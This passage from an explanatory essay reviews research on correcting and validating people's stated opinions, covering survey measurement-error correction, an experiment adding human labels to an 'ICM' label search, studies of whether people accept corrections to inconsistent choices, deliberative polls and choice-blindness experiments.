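Researchers can also use repeated questions to correct a group's results for random mistakes. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for surveys in which people choose between two invented options, such as two candidates who differ in party, experience and policies. The researcher varies these features at random to see how each one affects the choice.

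Clayton and colleagues reran eight published studies of this kind and repeated the first choice at the end of each set. Minutes later, people picked the same option about 77% of the time. None of the 9,472 respondents across all the surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

If everyone has a preference and reports the wrong one with probability τ, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

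agreement = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ).

Agreement of 80% means that τ is about .11, the figure in the second column of the table above. Once we know τ, we can correct the share of people who chose an option:

corrected share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ).

The correction changes an observed share of 60% to 63%. It always moves a share away from 50%, because random mistakes pull the share towards 50%. The correction can matter more when comparing groups, because some groups make more mistakes. Younger, male and non-white respondents were often less reliable. In the eight studies, the correction reversed the direction of about 5% of the differences between groups.

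This correction applies to groups. We can use it to estimate that about 11 of Ruth's 100 answers are wrong, but not to identify which ones. It also assumes that everyone has a preference to report. Suppose that 40% of people toss a coin each time they are asked, and 70% of the rest support a policy. The survey will find 62% support, and people will repeat 80% of their answers when asked again. The formula then gives 65%, although support among people with opinions is 70%.

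Repeating a question within minutes probably works only because these choices are complicated. Ruth would notice if an interviewer asked her twice in ten minutes whether taxes should be higher. Such choices could still be useful for her because they can state a trade-off. For example, she could choose between raising both health spending and taxes or changing neither. Her choice would show whether her two answers depend on where the money comes from.

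### Adding a few human labels to the search

Mahbub and colleagues fixed a few human labels in ICM and compared three ways to choose which questions to ask when a researcher can ask only a few: choosing the one whose label ICM assigned with the least confidence, choosing one at random, and active learning, which here meant choosing the one the chatbot answered with the least confidence when given examples.

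The reported results cover Britain, Indonesia and Nigeria. Each search used only one human label, and each country had four searches, one for each division of the data. The table gives the accuracy on new questions after the search.

| Country | Least certain label in ICM | Active learning | Random question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |

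Choosing by ICM's uncertainty did best in every country on this measure. But random choice gave more accurate labels in Indonesia (81% against 75%), although the text describes ICM's method as the best on label accuracy too.

The result for Nigeria is hard to interpret. Mahbub and colleagues describe a rise of more than thirty points from a "roughly even baseline", which would take accuracy above 80%, but the final figure is 70%. They may have meant a relative increase, since going from about 53% to 70% is a rise of roughly a third.

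Accuracy was also oddly low, at 37% or 42%, with one correct label held fixed. This suggests that the search results vary a lot between runs, and this experiment used only one random seed. The three countries were also the ones where ICM had done worst, so if some of those poor scores were bad luck, a second run would have improved them without any human label. The test is too small to show that one way of choosing questions is better, let alone that four labels are enough to describe a country.

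The labels probably didn't come from asking anyone either. Mahbub and colleagues call the experiments simulations, and their other gold labels are the most common survey answers. The experiment therefore can't show how real people would respond to the questions.

Adding the human labels lowered the coherence score and raised accuracy. We would expect the score to fall, because the search had fewer labels to adjust. But the result is some evidence against the idea that coherence makes value labels correct, since the most coherent labels the search had found were not the most accurate ones.

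Asking about the least certain labels would also miss some of the errors that matter most for Ruth. If the model assigns a high probability to a conservative voter opposing abortion rights, this method will never check that label. Suppose 20 of the 100 labels from a search are wrong, including 8 of the 20 least certain. Checking those 20 finds 8 errors, while checking 20 at random finds about 4. But only the random check gives an unbiased estimate of how many errors remain. Dividing the 20 questions between the two methods would be sensible.

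### Whether people accept the corrections

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports the best-known test of what people do when shown their inconsistencies. The 110 participants, mostly students, first considered six rules of rational choice. One was that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. The person choosing between three flats broke this rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants choose for themselves or have a rule determine their choice, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted each rule. To see whether people would accept any rule they were offered, they also offered the opposite of each one, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. About 10% accepted these opposite rules.

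Participants then chose between lotteries designed to make them break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, about as often as those who had not (24%). Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

| What people did | Ordinary rules, 468 conflicts | Opposite rules, 124 conflicts |
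|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The comparison with the opposite rules supports this. But people also changed a fifth of their choices to fit those rules, which the researchers had designed to be unattractive, so some of the 47% may reflect people going along with what the screen suggested.

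The overall figure also hides large differences between rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and found that people clearly favoured the ordinary rule over its opposite for only two of the six: the rule about A, B and C, and the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change which of two options you prefer. They tested the second rule again in a new online experiment with 451 people. On average, people who had broken it revised 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule, a real difference that still left most violations in place.

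There was no such difference online for the rule that people break in Allais's lottery problem. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it with 500 people, who changed their choices in 31% of conflicts, whether with the rule or with its opposite. Without the opposite rule for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that people were correcting their mistakes.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not understand how the more complicated rules apply to their choices. People may also disagree with the rules. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that they think their violations are rational and keep them on purpose. It describes experiments like Nielsen and Rehbeck's as involving some "education" or "preaching".

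Tiredness could explain why people left some of the conflicts unresolved. In a version of the experiment that produced more conflicts, people left 33% of the first conflicts they saw for each rule unresolved, but 65% of the last. So a researcher should show Ruth only a few changes at a time, in random order. If she doesn't accept one, it is safer to record the question as unresolved than as a firm refusal.

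These were choices between small lotteries, and opinions usually have no comparable rule. Ruth has probably never accepted a principle that forbids wanting more health spending without higher taxes. The researcher could first ask whether she thinks "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" mean the same thing. If she does, her answers conflict by her own standard and she can decide which to change; otherwise, there is nothing to correct.

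### What information and discussion change

Ruth may also want to know more before deciding, especially about the trade treaty. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, which show what can happen when people learn more about an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, then invite them to spend a few days together. Participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator, question experts and politicians, and answer the survey again.

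Opinions can change a lot. In 2019, more than 500 American voters took part in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Among the Republicans who took part, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. The organisers also surveyed a control group that did not attend, which helps to separate the effect of the event from the effect of the news.

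It is less clear that discussion makes people's opinions fit together. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) compared how participants in several deliberative polls ranked policy options before and after deliberating. The rankings came closer to fitting a single line on which each person has one ideal point, mostly on issues that had received little public attention. But participants did not generally agree more about which option was best.

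Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Nick Allum (2005) instead used five British deliberative polls to study constraint, which is how closely answers to related questions are connected. Constraint increased on some topics, but not consistently. If reflection reliably made opinions coherent, we would expect a clearer pattern. A search for maximum coherence may therefore go well beyond where people's own thinking would take them.

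A deliberative poll also changes what is being measured. People's answers beforehand are better evidence of what they would say if asked again tomorrow, while their answers afterwards are better evidence of what they would accept on reflection. If Ruth reads about the treaty and then opposes it, her new opinion may be sound, but it doesn't show that she opposed the treaty all along. Briefing materials that present an issue as a choice between growth and jobs may also lead people to organise their views around that choice.

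### Confirming a value or creating one

If Ruth accepts a changed answer, she may be recognising a view she already held or adopting a new one. People can find it hard to tell which they are doing. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. When they asked participants to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many gave good arguments for the opposite of what they had said.

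In a later experiment by Strandberg and colleagues (2018), people who had accepted false versions of their political answers still leaned towards them a week later. The shift was larger among those who had given reasons for the false answers. So the follow-up interview in step 7 can reveal agreement that was only polite, but it can't rule out that the researcher changed Ruth's mind. Asking her to justify the new answer would make such a change more likely.

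The researcher could estimate how readily people go along with suggestions by mixing in some changes that the search did not propose, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck used their opposite rules. This requires no deception, since the screen could say that some of the alternatives come from a computer program and others are there for comparison. If people accept the comparison changes as often as the search's changes, their agreement is no evidence that the search was right.

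A person's acceptance of a proposed change is also weaker evidence when the search is poor. Suppose people accept 80% of changes that match their real opinion and 25% of those that don't. If half the proposed changes are right, an accepted one has a .40 / (.40 + .125) = 76% chance of being right. If only a fifth are right, the chance falls to .16 / (.16 + .20) = 44%. A poor search can therefore produce labels that the person approved one by one but that mostly don't match her real opinion.

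This is a serious problem if the aim is to recover opinions Ruth already had, but less serious if the aim is to find what she would endorse on reflection. In reflective equilibrium, people are supposed to revise their judgements, and a value isn't suspect just because it is new. The test is then whether she understood the choice, heard the case for both answers and could easily have said no. A label she accepted because a program had already filled it in would fail that test, even if she never changed it afterwards.

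For either aim, the record should keep Ruth's original answer, the proposed one, what she saw before deciding and what she said later. Her record might then show that she confirmed her support for health spending and abortion rights and her opposition to higher taxes. It could list her as torn on immigration, and keep both answers about the poor if the two phrases mean different things to her. If she says she has no view on the treaty, that entry stays blank, and an AI system acting for her would have to ask her before taking a side.
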